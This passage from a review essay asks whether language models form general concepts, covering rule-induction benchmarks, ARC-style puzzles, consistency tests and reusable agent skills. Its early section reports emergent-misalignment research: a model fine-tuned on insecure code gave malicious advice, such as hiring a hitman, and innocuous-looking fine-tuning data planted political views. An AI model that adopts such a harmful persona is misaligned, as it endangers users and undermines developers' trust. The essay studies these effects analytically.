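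Later work found that models can make such inferences about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes an experiment in which models trained only to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies the related ability to use facts from earlier training data to interpret examples of behaviour seen later.

### When a model learns a broader type than intended

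Training on a narrow set of examples can also teach a model a much broader type of behaviour than its developers wanted. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The data contained no mention of harming people. Yet on a set of unrelated questions, the model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For example, it advised someone who was tired of their husband to hire a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

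The effect depended on what the examples seemed to illustrate. The same code did not produce it when the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers. If the user asked for the flawed code, it looks like the work of a helpful assistant. Otherwise it looks like the work of an assistant trying to harm its user, and such an assistant would probably give bad advice about other things too.

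The developers meant to teach the model a fact about one kind of task, but the model over-generalised it to a whole type of character. Its pre-training data probably already contained many descriptions of malicious characters. Betley and colleagues review research that supports this explanation by identifying internal features, including one for a "toxic persona", that strengthen during the narrow training and then activate on unrelated questions.

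The generalisation was uneven, with harmful answers more common when the question asked for a reply in the form of code, as in the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. How far the training generalises therefore depends partly on how the model already represents the question.

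Emergent misalignment is generally more common in larger and more capable models, reaching about 50% in GPT-4.1 while being rare in weaker models. This is further evidence that the decline with size in the invented taxonomy isn't a general rule. A large model may be slower to build a new category from a few dozen facts but quick to apply a broad one it already has.

Training on harmless examples can also produce a type. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The model then expressed matching political views on subjects far from economics. Fine-tuning on answers about music, such as a preference for country music, had the same effect. A developer who checked those examples one at a time might see nothing wrong, because the political type appears only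 in what they have in common.

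## Can a model form a new type from examples in the prompt?

A model may also have to form a type from its prompt by inferring an unstated rule from a few instances and applying it to a new one. Researchers call this rule induction or inductive reasoning. The attention heads that track ABA and ABB patterns show that a model can do this when the rule concerns only which item repeats, but most types involve more than repetition.

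Suppose a prompt records what happened at stations D1 to D3 when one more carton arrived, but doesn't explain how the stations work.

| Station | Cartons in a full row | Cartons already waiting | Cartons released |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| D2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| D3 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The rule is that a station releases a whole row when the new carton completes it, and otherwise releases nothing. Suppose a user asks about station D4, which has a row of six and two cartons waiting. The right answer is 0, which a model could reach by working out the rule or by copying the answer from D1, the most similar example. If D4 had a row of eight and six cartons waiting, the rule would still give 0, but copying the most similar example, now D3, would give 8. One right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has formed a type.

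Asking the model to state the rule provides more evidence, but a stated rule can mislead too. People follow many grammar rules they can't put into words, and a model might likewise use a rule it states badly. It might also state the rule correctly and then miscount the cartons. The most informative studies score the stated rule and the answer on the new case separately.

### Reasoning from similar examples

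In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are poor at reasoning from rules but good at reasoning from similar examples, which they call neighbours. They generated rules that change a list of digits by adding, copying, scaling, swapping or overwriting some of them. For example, one rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The model was usually given five examples of a rule, then had to state the rule or apply it to a new list.

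With lists of three digits, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and got the new list right 68% of the time. Claude 3.5 stated the right rule 44% of the time and got the new list right 79% of the time. With lists of five digits, Claude 3.5 stated the right rule 22% of the time but got the new list right 65% of the time.

To check whether the new lists were just easier to guess, the researchers altered one example in each prompt so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's scores on both tasks fell by about three-quarters, so it was not simply guessing. Claude 3.5's score fell by 81% for stating rules and 66% for new lists, so it may have guessed a little more on the new lists.

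Part of the gap is probably because rules are hard to put into words. In a further test with lists, the researchers added five solved problems to the prompt. GPT-4o's score for stating rules rose from 46% to 63%, while its score on new lists stayed at 76%. The solved problems may have shown the model how to express rules it was already finding.

The evidence for neighbours comes from changing which examples the model sees. Li and colleagues define the distance between an example *x* and the new list *t* as the largest difference between digits in the same position:

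*distance = max |xₖ − tₖ|*

By this measure, [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are a distance of 1 apart. Given five random examples of a rule for lists of five digits, GPT-4o got 66% of new lists right. It got 84% right when every example was within a distance of 1 of the new list, but 49% when every digit in every example differed by more than 1 from the digit in the same position in the new list.

Neighbours also helped only within a limited range. The researchers took problems that GPT-4o had solved and tested the same rule on other lists. In one set of tests with similar examples, it got more than 90% of the lists within a distance of 1 right, but it got only about half right in another set with lists drawn from the full range.

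But copying can't explain all of this. The rule above turns [3, 3, 7] into [10, 10, 7], which is the wrong answer for [3, 4, 7]. To get [11, 11, 7], a model has to raise the first two numbers by one, so it must have found how they depend on the second number of the input. That relationship holds for every list, including those unlike the examples, so a model that correctly adjusts the answers to similar examples has found part of the rule. Copying also doesn't explain how GPT-4o got 49% right with no similar examples.

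Similar examples would also help a learner that was looking for a rule. If two lists differ in only one digit, the learner can easily see what that digit does. But similar examples don't show what happens on very different lists, so even an ideal rule learner could be less accurate there. So although the experiments show that models often answer correctly without being able to state the rule, the models may still have one.

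The models also did best when the examples and the new case had the same format, and worse when, for instance, the examples were lists and the new case was a story about trading goods. This resembles the earlier finding that function vectors for one relation differ between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

All the models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Coloured-grid puzzles provide newer evidence on whether models reason from rules.

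### Coloured grids and unintended rules

The best-known test of rule induction is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly models improved on ARC-AGI-1. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of the puzzles. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a different set at low effort and 88% at high effort. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. Reasoning models have thus passed human performance on ARC-AGI-1, and developers now report scores on its harder successors. The remaining question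 about ARC-AGI-1 is whether models solve the puzzles using the rules their designers intended.

ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC-AGI-1, with 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reported that people substantially outperformed the programs of the time. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, found that GPT-4 was still far behind people, and that GPT-4V, the version that accepted images, did worse than GPT-4.

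Beger, Mitchell and colleagues tested three reasoning models on these puzzles. Each model had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. It received the grids as images or as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. The table shows results at medium reasoning effort with Python tools available.

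| Solver | Right grids, from numbers | Right grids, from images | Share of right grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | about 7% |

In the last column, models received the grids as numbers and people saw them as images. With numbers, o3 matched or slightly beat people, but about a quarter of its right answers came with a rule the designers had not intended.

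In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude produced this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by each colour's code number, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least common colours, sort them by code number, and choose the second. It gave the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary, and different ones could have made it fail.

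In these cases, Gemini and Claude found rules rather than just copying a similar example. Several rules can fit the same few examples, and each picks out a different type. As with the station puzzle, a new case can distinguish between the rules only if they lead to different answers for it.

The gap between models and people may be smaller than the table suggests. People saw images, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have used the colour codes if they had been given numbers. The researchers also could not classify the rules people gave for about 19% of their right answers, so the figure of 7% for people is a minimum. If all of those rules were unintended, it would be about 26%, close to o3's, but that is unlikely.

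A model may also state a rule it didn't use. In more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the model's grid matched its stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence, though a model could still write a rule to fit an answer it had reached some other way. The rules also varied between attempts, and a model may find the intended rule on one attempt and a shortcut on the next. When each model tried 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles it could be judged on.

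When the puzzles were shown as images, the models were better at finding rules than at producing grids. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, and Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Grid accuracy therefore overstated their grasp of the intended concepts when the puzzles were presented as numbers and understated it when they were presented as images.

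### Newer models and more examples

*ConceptARC at Scale* also shows how fast models have improved at finding rules, although its best model rarely solved all ten test cases of a puzzle. Qwen3-32B got 10.5% of the test cases right. Qwen3.5-27B, which is newer and slightly smaller, got about six times as many right. The puzzles were new, so memorised answers can't explain the improvement.

Progress was uneven across concepts. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of cases right in puzzles about the centre of something, but 40% for putting objects in order, 36% for "same or different" and 33% for counting. The harder concepts require the model to compare objects or keep a tally, so a model could form the right rule and still misapply it.

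Models may also settle on a partial rule because they see only three examples. The researchers tested this with a small network that learned the puzzles through training instead of from a prompt. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 17.6% of test cases right and fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it got 77.4% right and fully solved 58.3%, more than any of the large models, which had seen only three. People had checked that three examples were enough to infer each rule, but they may have relied on expectations that a network lacks. A plant that describes only stations D1 to D3 to a model may face the same problem, and adding a few varied examples could help more than using a larger model.

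The researchers also looked for types that extend across puzzles. They recorded a model's activations just after the third example, then compared one puzzle's activations with those of two others, one that shared some property with it and one that didn't, to see which was closer. By chance, the matching puzzle would be closer half the time. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, were closer 73.4% of the time at the best layer. For puzzles that shared a broader concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%.

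Puzzles with the same operation often look alike, so the researchers repeated the test using only visually similar pairs. The figure for operations fell only to 71.6%. The model therefore groups new puzzles partly by the operation they require. However, recolouring and moving had probably appeared in its training data, so this looks more like recognising a known type than forming a new one. The researchers also did not test whether changing the activations would change the model's answers.

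### Rules stated in words

To form a type from examples, a model must find a rule and follow it when it conflicts with familiar patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested only whether models can follow such a rule. Their prompts described invented languages but gave no examples of correct output. They wanted to test the claim that models merely reuse surface patterns from their training text, such as which words tend to occur together.

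They used GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a version of Llama 3 that had only been pre-trained, and Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs per rule, in three kinds of task:

- **Stories.** One prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English and asked for a story in a language built from them. Another listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's typical output, rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in the first case and 0.2% in the second.
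- **Verbs.** The models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar in every model.
- **Translation.** The models translated between two invented languages. In the first, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so copying an ending would change the tense. A correct answer had to satisfy about 15 such requirements.

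The translations are the best evidence of abstraction, because Qwen3 with extended reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly, and familiar word patterns seem unlikely to produce such an answer. A second translation task used mostly digits and punctuation, and the correct answer shared no symbols with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with extended reasoning typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Most of the models were therefore much worse at applying a rule to unfamiliar symbols.

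Some of the other comparisons were weak tests. Zimmerman and colleagues often counted a translation as evidence of following the rules if it was closer to the correct answer than random strings were, so a model could pass by using roughly the right symbols in roughly the right layout. The prompts for the two kinds of story also differed in more than the instruction to use the letter pairs. Llama 3 used hardly any more of the rare pairs when told to write in the new language.

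The study is good evidence against the claim that models only reuse surface patterns, but it provides little evidence about whether they can form a type from instances. The researchers could test this by giving the models several translated sentences without the rules and comparing the results with those from the prompts that state the rules. That would distinguish trouble finding a rule from trouble following it.

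An earlier paper, *Conceptual and Unbiased Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models could write a general procedure. It replaced specific names in questions with types, so that "Is Miami on the American West Coast?" became "Is City X on Coast Y?" Models then had to write a program that would work for any city and coast. Their scores were 9% to 28% lower than when they reasoned through the original questions step by step. Programming mistakes may explain some of the drop, since the original questions did not require a program.

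### What consistency can measure

Consistency across variants of a problem measures type-level competence even when a model can't state its rule, as long as the variants are different enough. In the station puzzle, a model that always copied the most similar example would be right about a station with a row of six and zero, one or two cartons waiting. It would fail if the row held 12 cartons and 11 were waiting, because it would answer 8.

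An early test of this kind used school mathematics. GPT-4 had scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps to solve. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) then showed that controlled changes to such problems can lower strong scores, as Zimmerman and colleagues note. Such a drop suggests that a model has learned something narrower than a general method, but occasional slips could also cause it.

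Current models do far better, but they still aren't fully consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four. In one family, each question shows a sign or a board with coloured letters. One question asks for the colour of the third letter in each word, and another asks for the colours of all the vowels.

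Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers were right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right is:

*consistency = (c/6) × ((c − 1)/5) × ((c − 2)/4) × ((c − 3)/3)*

Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, which is the chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. This is stricter than the engineering test's worst-answer scoring, which repeated only one question. A model that makes one mistake in a family's 24 answers has 96% accuracy but a family score of only one-third.

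The five best models got between 96% and 98% of questions right on a single try, and their family scores averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, at 92%. All five models solved at least one question in every family.

### Chance, vision or a missing concept?

Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 answers counts as a failure. The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have got all 16 answers right about 60% of the time (0.969¹⁶). They did much better than that, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in certain questions. How the mistakes are distributed within a family gives some indication of their cause.

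| Results for a family of four questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Occasional mistakes on any of the four | Chance errors in a skill that the model mostly has |
| All four wrong nearly every time | A missing concept or skill |
| One wrong every time, the others always right | Something particular to that question, such as a confusing image, or a shortcut that works only for the other three |

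Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and about half from questions it got wrong only some of the time. Errors on the second group are mostly due to chance, since the model can find the answer but doesn't do so reliably. The balance differs between models. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely switched between right and wrong answers on the same question, so nearly all of its shortfall came from a few questions it consistently got wrong.

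Few of the consistent failures look like a missing concept. If a model lacked the skill behind a family of questions, a mistake on one should make mistakes on the others much more likely. Gemini 4 Carbon's family scores would have averaged 77.4% if its failures on the four questions were unrelated, and the actual average was 80.5%. The difference was similarly small for the other leading models. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family, it usually missed only one of the four questions.

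Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total. This suggests that something in the question itself is difficult, although models with similar training data might also share a gap.

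Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers. It classified 73% as errors in reading an image, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, and a second model gave almost the same share. Extra reasoning did little to fix these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. The gain on mathematics suggests that the model already had the necessary concepts and made fewer mistakes when it reasoned for longer.

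In the clearest failures of abstraction, about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question. For instance, it might give the standard answer to a well-known riddle even though a crucial detail had been changed. This is a kind of over-generalisation, because the model treats the new question as another instance of the familiar one. Some errors that seem visual could also come from a narrow concept, such as a way of counting that works only when objects don't overlap. Researchers could check by describing the same scene in words. If the model then counted correctly, its vision would be the more likely problem.

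The 86% is therefore weak evidence that models can't form types. It is also weak evidence that they can, because only four of the 136 families test whether a model can find a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. Most of the others test familiar skills such as counting, reading and sorting. The questions also aren't typical of what people ask, since the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

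The results also don't show that models are less consistent than people. Four people each answered the original question in every family once, and they averaged 90.8% correct, below the five best models. The researchers did not test people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so we don't know how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

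## Do models write reusable components or one-off ones?

Language models also write programs, planning rules and "skills" (routines that an agent saves for later tasks). These offer a separate way to test whether models form type-level concepts, because anyone can read them and try them in another system. A component is type-level if it takes the details of each instance as parameters and works unchanged in another system.

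Suppose a plant asks a model for code that responds to jams. The model could write a function for one conveyor:

```python
def handle_c3_jam():
    stop("R1")
    log("C3 jammed, so R1 stopped")
```

Or it could write a class for conveyors in general:

```python
class Conveyor:
    def __init__(self, name, feeder):
        self.name = name
        self.feeder = feeder

    def handle_jam(self):
        stop(self.feeder)
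        log(f"{self.name} jammed, so {self.feeder} stopped")
```

The second plant can't use the function, but it can use the class by writing `Conveyor("C5", "labelling machine")`.

A class with parameters can still over-generalise from C3. For example, it might fix every conveyor's speed at half a metre per second, and people might not notice until the second plant ran it. A model may also write a tidy class because programmers usually do. A one-off function doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, since a single conveyor doesn't need a class. Testing the component on a new case gives better evidence of whether the model has the concept.

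### Libraries with hardly any reuse

Early results showed little reuse. LEGO-Prover, a theorem-proving system, had a language model save lemmas, which are small proved results that can help prove larger ones. TroVE had a model save Python functions while it solved mathematics problems. The developers of both systems reported higher accuracy, but *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) found that the systems rarely used any lemma or function more than once.

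LEGO-Prover saved more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them appeared in the model's prompt during an attempt that solved a problem, and just one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE ended up with 15 functions. Correct solutions reused two of them, three times in total across 3,201 questions.

TroVE's higher accuracy seems to have come from something other than its library. When the researchers stopped it from using the library but kept the number of attempts the same, it did better on three of the four subjects they tested. They suggest that it had benefited from making many attempts and choosing the most common answer. They also acknowledge that the questions may have offered few chances for reuse, because the questions varied so much and Python's standard libraries already covered most of what they had in common.

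*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. No lemma appeared word for word in more than one successful proof. The researchers also looked for looser reuse, in which a model adapts a lemma, by measuring how many of the lemma's words a proof left out or replaced. The lemmas in a prompt resembled the resulting proof more than other lemmas did, so the models were using them. But these lemmas were no more likely than others to resemble two proofs, which suggests that each one fitted a single problem.

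LEGO-Prover needed about six times as much computation per attempt as a simpler method when both used the GPT-4o models, and 14 times as much when both used o3-mini. Its advantage disappeared when the two methods had equal computation.

### Skills that carry over

Newer agents do reuse some of their own code. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to control robots in 330 simulated tasks. After each task, the agent saved useful routines and notes in a library for the next one. The researchers compared these runs with others in which the library was empty at the start of every task. A separate program scored the results from starting positions the agent had never seen.

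The library helped most when a model's success rate without it was between 30% and 80%, adding 12 percentage points on average. It added only 3 points when that rate was lower and 0.9 when it was higher. On the hardest group of tasks, it raised Kimi K3's success rate from 30.1% to 51.9%.

In one of these tasks, a robot had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without the library, Kimi K3's program gripped the banana at the wrong angle and failed from all ten starting positions. With the library, the program called a routine from an earlier banana task, which finds the banana's long axis and grips across it, and succeeded from all ten. The routine isn't tied to one scene, but the example doesn't show whether it would work on other long objects, such as a cucumber.

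Wang and colleagues found that routines for gripping and control carried over to new tasks and even to a different simulator, while complete solutions to particular tasks did not. A model's own library could also be poor. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 46.9% of the hardest tasks with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with another model's, so it could evidently use saved code well but had saved less useful code itself.

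Other studies report high rates of reuse that are harder to interpret:

- In *LAGO* (2026), between 78.8% and 86.4% of the routines that agents ran came from the library. This counts how often the system retrieved a routine, not whether the routine helped.
- In *SkillCraft* (2026), agents called their skills 2.3 to 3 times on average in easy tasks and 3 to 4.9 times in hard ones. The hard tasks repeat the same operations more often by design, so an agent could get a high count from a routine that is useful in only one task.
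- *Skill-Pro* (2026) calculates the share of stored skills that an agent has used at least once. By contrast, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in at least two proofs.

Whether a skill improves results seems to depend on how the agent produced it. In *SkillsBench* (2026), three agents wrote skills before attempting each task. They did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse than with no skills, while skills that people had selected improved their results by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that keeps a change to a skill only if a trial run shows progress on the problem the change was meant to fix. The system reached a pass rate of 60.7% on the same benchmark, higher than with the human-selected skills. That shows models can write useful skills if they test them, but not that the skills are reusable, because a one-off script would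 also raise the pass rate on the task it was written for.

Useful skills can also interfere with one another. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment on sets of skills that had all helped. Expanding each set to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 percentage points. The researchers had picked favourable cases, so the drop might be smaller for a typical library. Still, the result suggests that an agent also needs to know which cases a skill applies to.

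### From one website to another

Testing an agent's skills on a second website can show whether they are reusable. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), an agent's skill for finding a product worked on the website of the retailer Target, which the agent had not seen when it wrote the skill. Its skill for sorting products failed there. The idea of sorting still applied, but the code was specific to the first site's buttons, and Target's site opens a sidebar for sorting.

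*Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in three systems that write such skills. Agents reused skills much less on a new site of the same kind than on new tasks on a familiar site, and less still on a different kind of site.

The SkillMigrator system stores each skill with empty slots and a sketch of the page's layout. A slot for a title also accepts labels such as "headline", "subject" or "summary". The system can therefore use a skill it learned from posting on a forum to write a product review. Such a skill is much closer to a type-level concept, but a clustering program finds the general patterns of action behind the skills, so the language model doesn't form them alone.

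On one benchmark, SkillMigrator needed an average of 5.4 model actions per successful task, compared with 5.9 for PolySkill, the best of the earlier systems. But SkillMigrator completed only 45.7% of the tasks, compared with PolySkill's 49.3%. Since the averages leave out failed tasks, some of the difference in actions could come from SkillMigrator failing at longer tasks.

### Organising rules by role

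A component with parameters can still be applied to the wrong type of object. Suppose the second plant has a machine that looks like a conveyor but holds cartons until a full row is waiting. Code that classifies machines by appearance would apply the conveyor rules to it. *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by organising rules around what an object does.

RoleWorld is a system for playing a survival game with 22 goals, such as collecting wood. It works in two stages:

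1. **Learning roles.** A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, plays up to five rounds of the original game. It writes rules for general roles, such as "source", an object that yields a material. It merges two roles if they have the same trigger and the same structure of conditions and effects, and turns the remaining differences into parameters, such as which material the object yields.
2. **Matching objects to roles.** A weaker model then plays changed versions of the game, in which cows may attack or stone may yield diamonds. The rules stay fixed, but the system keeps revising its beliefs about each object's role and parameters.

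After every action, the system updates the probability of each hypothesis about the objects:

*new probability ∝ old probability × probability the hypothesis gave to what happened*

If a tree yields coal when the system predicted wood, the system first changes the material parameter. If it predicted the wrong *kind* of effect, and no parameter can explain the difference, it reconsiders the object's role. For the machine that looks like a conveyor, the equivalent would be to keep both sets of rules and change only which set applies.

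The table shows the average reward over seven changed versions of the game, for two models that played it.

| System | What it learns | Where it learned before the test | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | Rules drawn from reflecting on past play | Each changed game | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| PoE-World | Small programs organised by object type | Each changed game | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| WALL-E | Rules that correct the model's predictions | Each changed game | 1.5 | 5.4 |
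| WorldCoder | A program of the whole game | The original game only | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| RoleWorld | Rules organised by role | The original game only | 6.5 | 8.1 |

PoE-World (Piriyakulkij et al., 2025) combines many small programs, each about a type of object. It had five rounds to learn in each changed game, so its low scores don't measure how well its rules transfer, such as whether rules about cows fail when cows change. It also learned using the weaker models, as did IFR and WALL-E, whereas RoleWorld learned from GPT-5.6 Sol.

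WorldCoder is the fairest comparison, because it also learned from GPT-5.6 Sol in the original game. RoleWorld did much better, partly because it also gives the playing model a guide that organises the predicted effects and suggests when to test an assumption. Without the guide, RoleWorld's average reward with Qwen3-8B fell from 6.5 to 1.2, below WorldCoder's 2.5. When the researchers kept the same roles but replaced Qwen3-8B with a planning program they had designed, the average reward rose to 12.2. The roles therefore contained useful knowledge, but Qwen3-8B couldn't make much use of it without the guide.

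Reassigning objects' roles mattered most in the version of the game that changed what each task required. In that version, RoleWorld scored 1.4 when it could adjust only the parameters and 6.8 when it could also reassign roles.

In RoleWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol derived the roles from records of play, which is fairly close to forming types from instances. However, Xiao and colleagues gave the model a language of possible events and effects and required it to separate roles from parameters. Every version of the game also had the same objects and goals. The experiment shows that a model can write transferable types within a structure designed for that purpose, but not that it would do so without one.

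### Merging actions into more general ones

A planning domain describes the actions available in a setting, what each action requires and what it changes. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o detailed domains and asked for simpler, more general versions. They tested 35 examples five times each, and human experts scored the results. The table shows the average score for each kind of example.

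| What GPT-4o had to do | Example | Required changes it got right |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a parameter | Leave out a hotel room's view | 99.7% |
| Merge alternative actions | Turn booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb into booking accommodation | 97.3% |
| Merge a sequence of actions | Turn entering a username and then a password into logging in | 80.1% |
| Merge alternative sequences | Turn preparing and teaching a workshop, either on campus or online, into one action | 60.8% |

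GPT-4o was almost perfect at dropping parameters, even without a worked example in the prompt. The other results in the table come from prompts that included a worked example. Without one, the score for merging alternative actions was 91%.

Merging alternative sequences is the hardest because the model must find what two different procedures have in common. GPT-4o usually handled the actions better than their conditions. It often wrote a condition as "A or B" instead of defining one general condition that covered both, although the prompt had ruled out "or". In a plant, this would be like writing "a conveyor has delivered the carton or a vehicle has delivered the carton" instead of defining "delivered". The "or" condition would not cover a third way of moving cartons.

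The results are weaker evidence about whether a model would choose a sensible type by itself, because Banihashemi and colleagues always stated the purpose of the abstraction. In the travel example, they asked for a version that abstracted over kinds of transport and accommodation. They also did not test whether the general actions worked in a second domain. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

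### World models that run but don't match

It is easy to check that a generated component runs, but this reveals little about whether it is right. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could turn written descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Each formal model had to specify the players, the possible states and what each action does.

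Of 135 formal models, 134 passed an automated audit, which checked, for instance, that probabilities added up to 1. The researchers then compared each one with a reference they had written, matching up players, states and actions that had different names. They calculated two shares and combined them:

*agreement = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)*

Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supports. The average agreement was 0.366, and only 28 matched the reference exactly. Coverage was higher than precision for all five language models, so they mostly added structure that wasn't in the reference. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the instructions explicitly excluded and produced 101 states.

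Some of the disagreement is legitimate. If a reference describes a conveyor as running or jammed, a version that adds "slowing down" would lose points even if it were more realistic. Average agreement also varied more between games (0.095 to 0.634) than between language models (0.171 to 0.498), which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that some games have several reasonable descriptions.

The score also can't distinguish type-level programs from instance-level ones. Suppose one program defines a conveyor class and another repeats the same rule separately for C1, C2, C3 and C4. Both produce the same states and transitions, so they get the same score, but only the first would be easy to use for C5. The low average shows that a language model can write a program that runs but misdescribes the situation. To test whether a program is type-level, researchers would have to change the instances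 and see how much of it still worked.

### When people supply the types

Much engineering software avoids the problem by giving the language model its types. *LLM-enabled Instance Model Generation* (Pan, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) supplied a metamodel, a formal list of the classes, properties and connections that a description may use. A metamodel for a factory might define a conveyor as something that has a speed and feeds another machine. The language model had to read a description of a particular system and list the instances in it.

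GPT-4o got 93% of the content right on average, counting both missing and invented items as errors, and Llama 3.1 8B got 60%. GPT-4o did best at identifying the objects, at 97%, and slightly worse at their connections and properties. All the final files were valid because a conventional program wrote them from the model's simpler output. When GPT-4o wrote the files itself, only 4% were valid.

These results are good evidence that a model can assign instances to known types. They don't test inheritance, because the prompt told the model not to infer missing details. If the text didn't state C3's speed, the right response was to leave it out.

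In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) went further by having agents build working simulations of factories. Their simulator, SimuLean, comes with a library of tested elements, including queues, machines, vehicles and cranes. Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid simulation in 93 of 108 attempts, usually in about two minutes.

Across all the models and settings tested, 30 attempts produced a simulation that ran but gave wrong answers. In half of these, the agent had stopped two machines for an operator's break but had not stopped the operator, so the simulation counted the operator as busy. Ready-made types don't prevent this mistake, because it lies in how the agent combined them.

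The agent didn't need the library for small systems. When it wrote six of the simulations from scratch in Python, all 18 attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 for the same tasks in SimuLean. But the researchers tested each program on the system it described, so a program full of one-off parts could pass as easily as one with reusable classes.

A larger case, a simulated welding workshop, gives limited evidence of how agents choose their own groupings. Three of six agents combined work beds of the same kind into one station with a count, so that they could vary the number of beds when looking for the best design. Agents that wrote the workshop in Python kept every bed separate. After the researchers corrected an error in the specification, nine further simulations agreed to within 0.8% regardless of how the agents had structured them, so the grouping was convenient but not needed to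 get the right answer.

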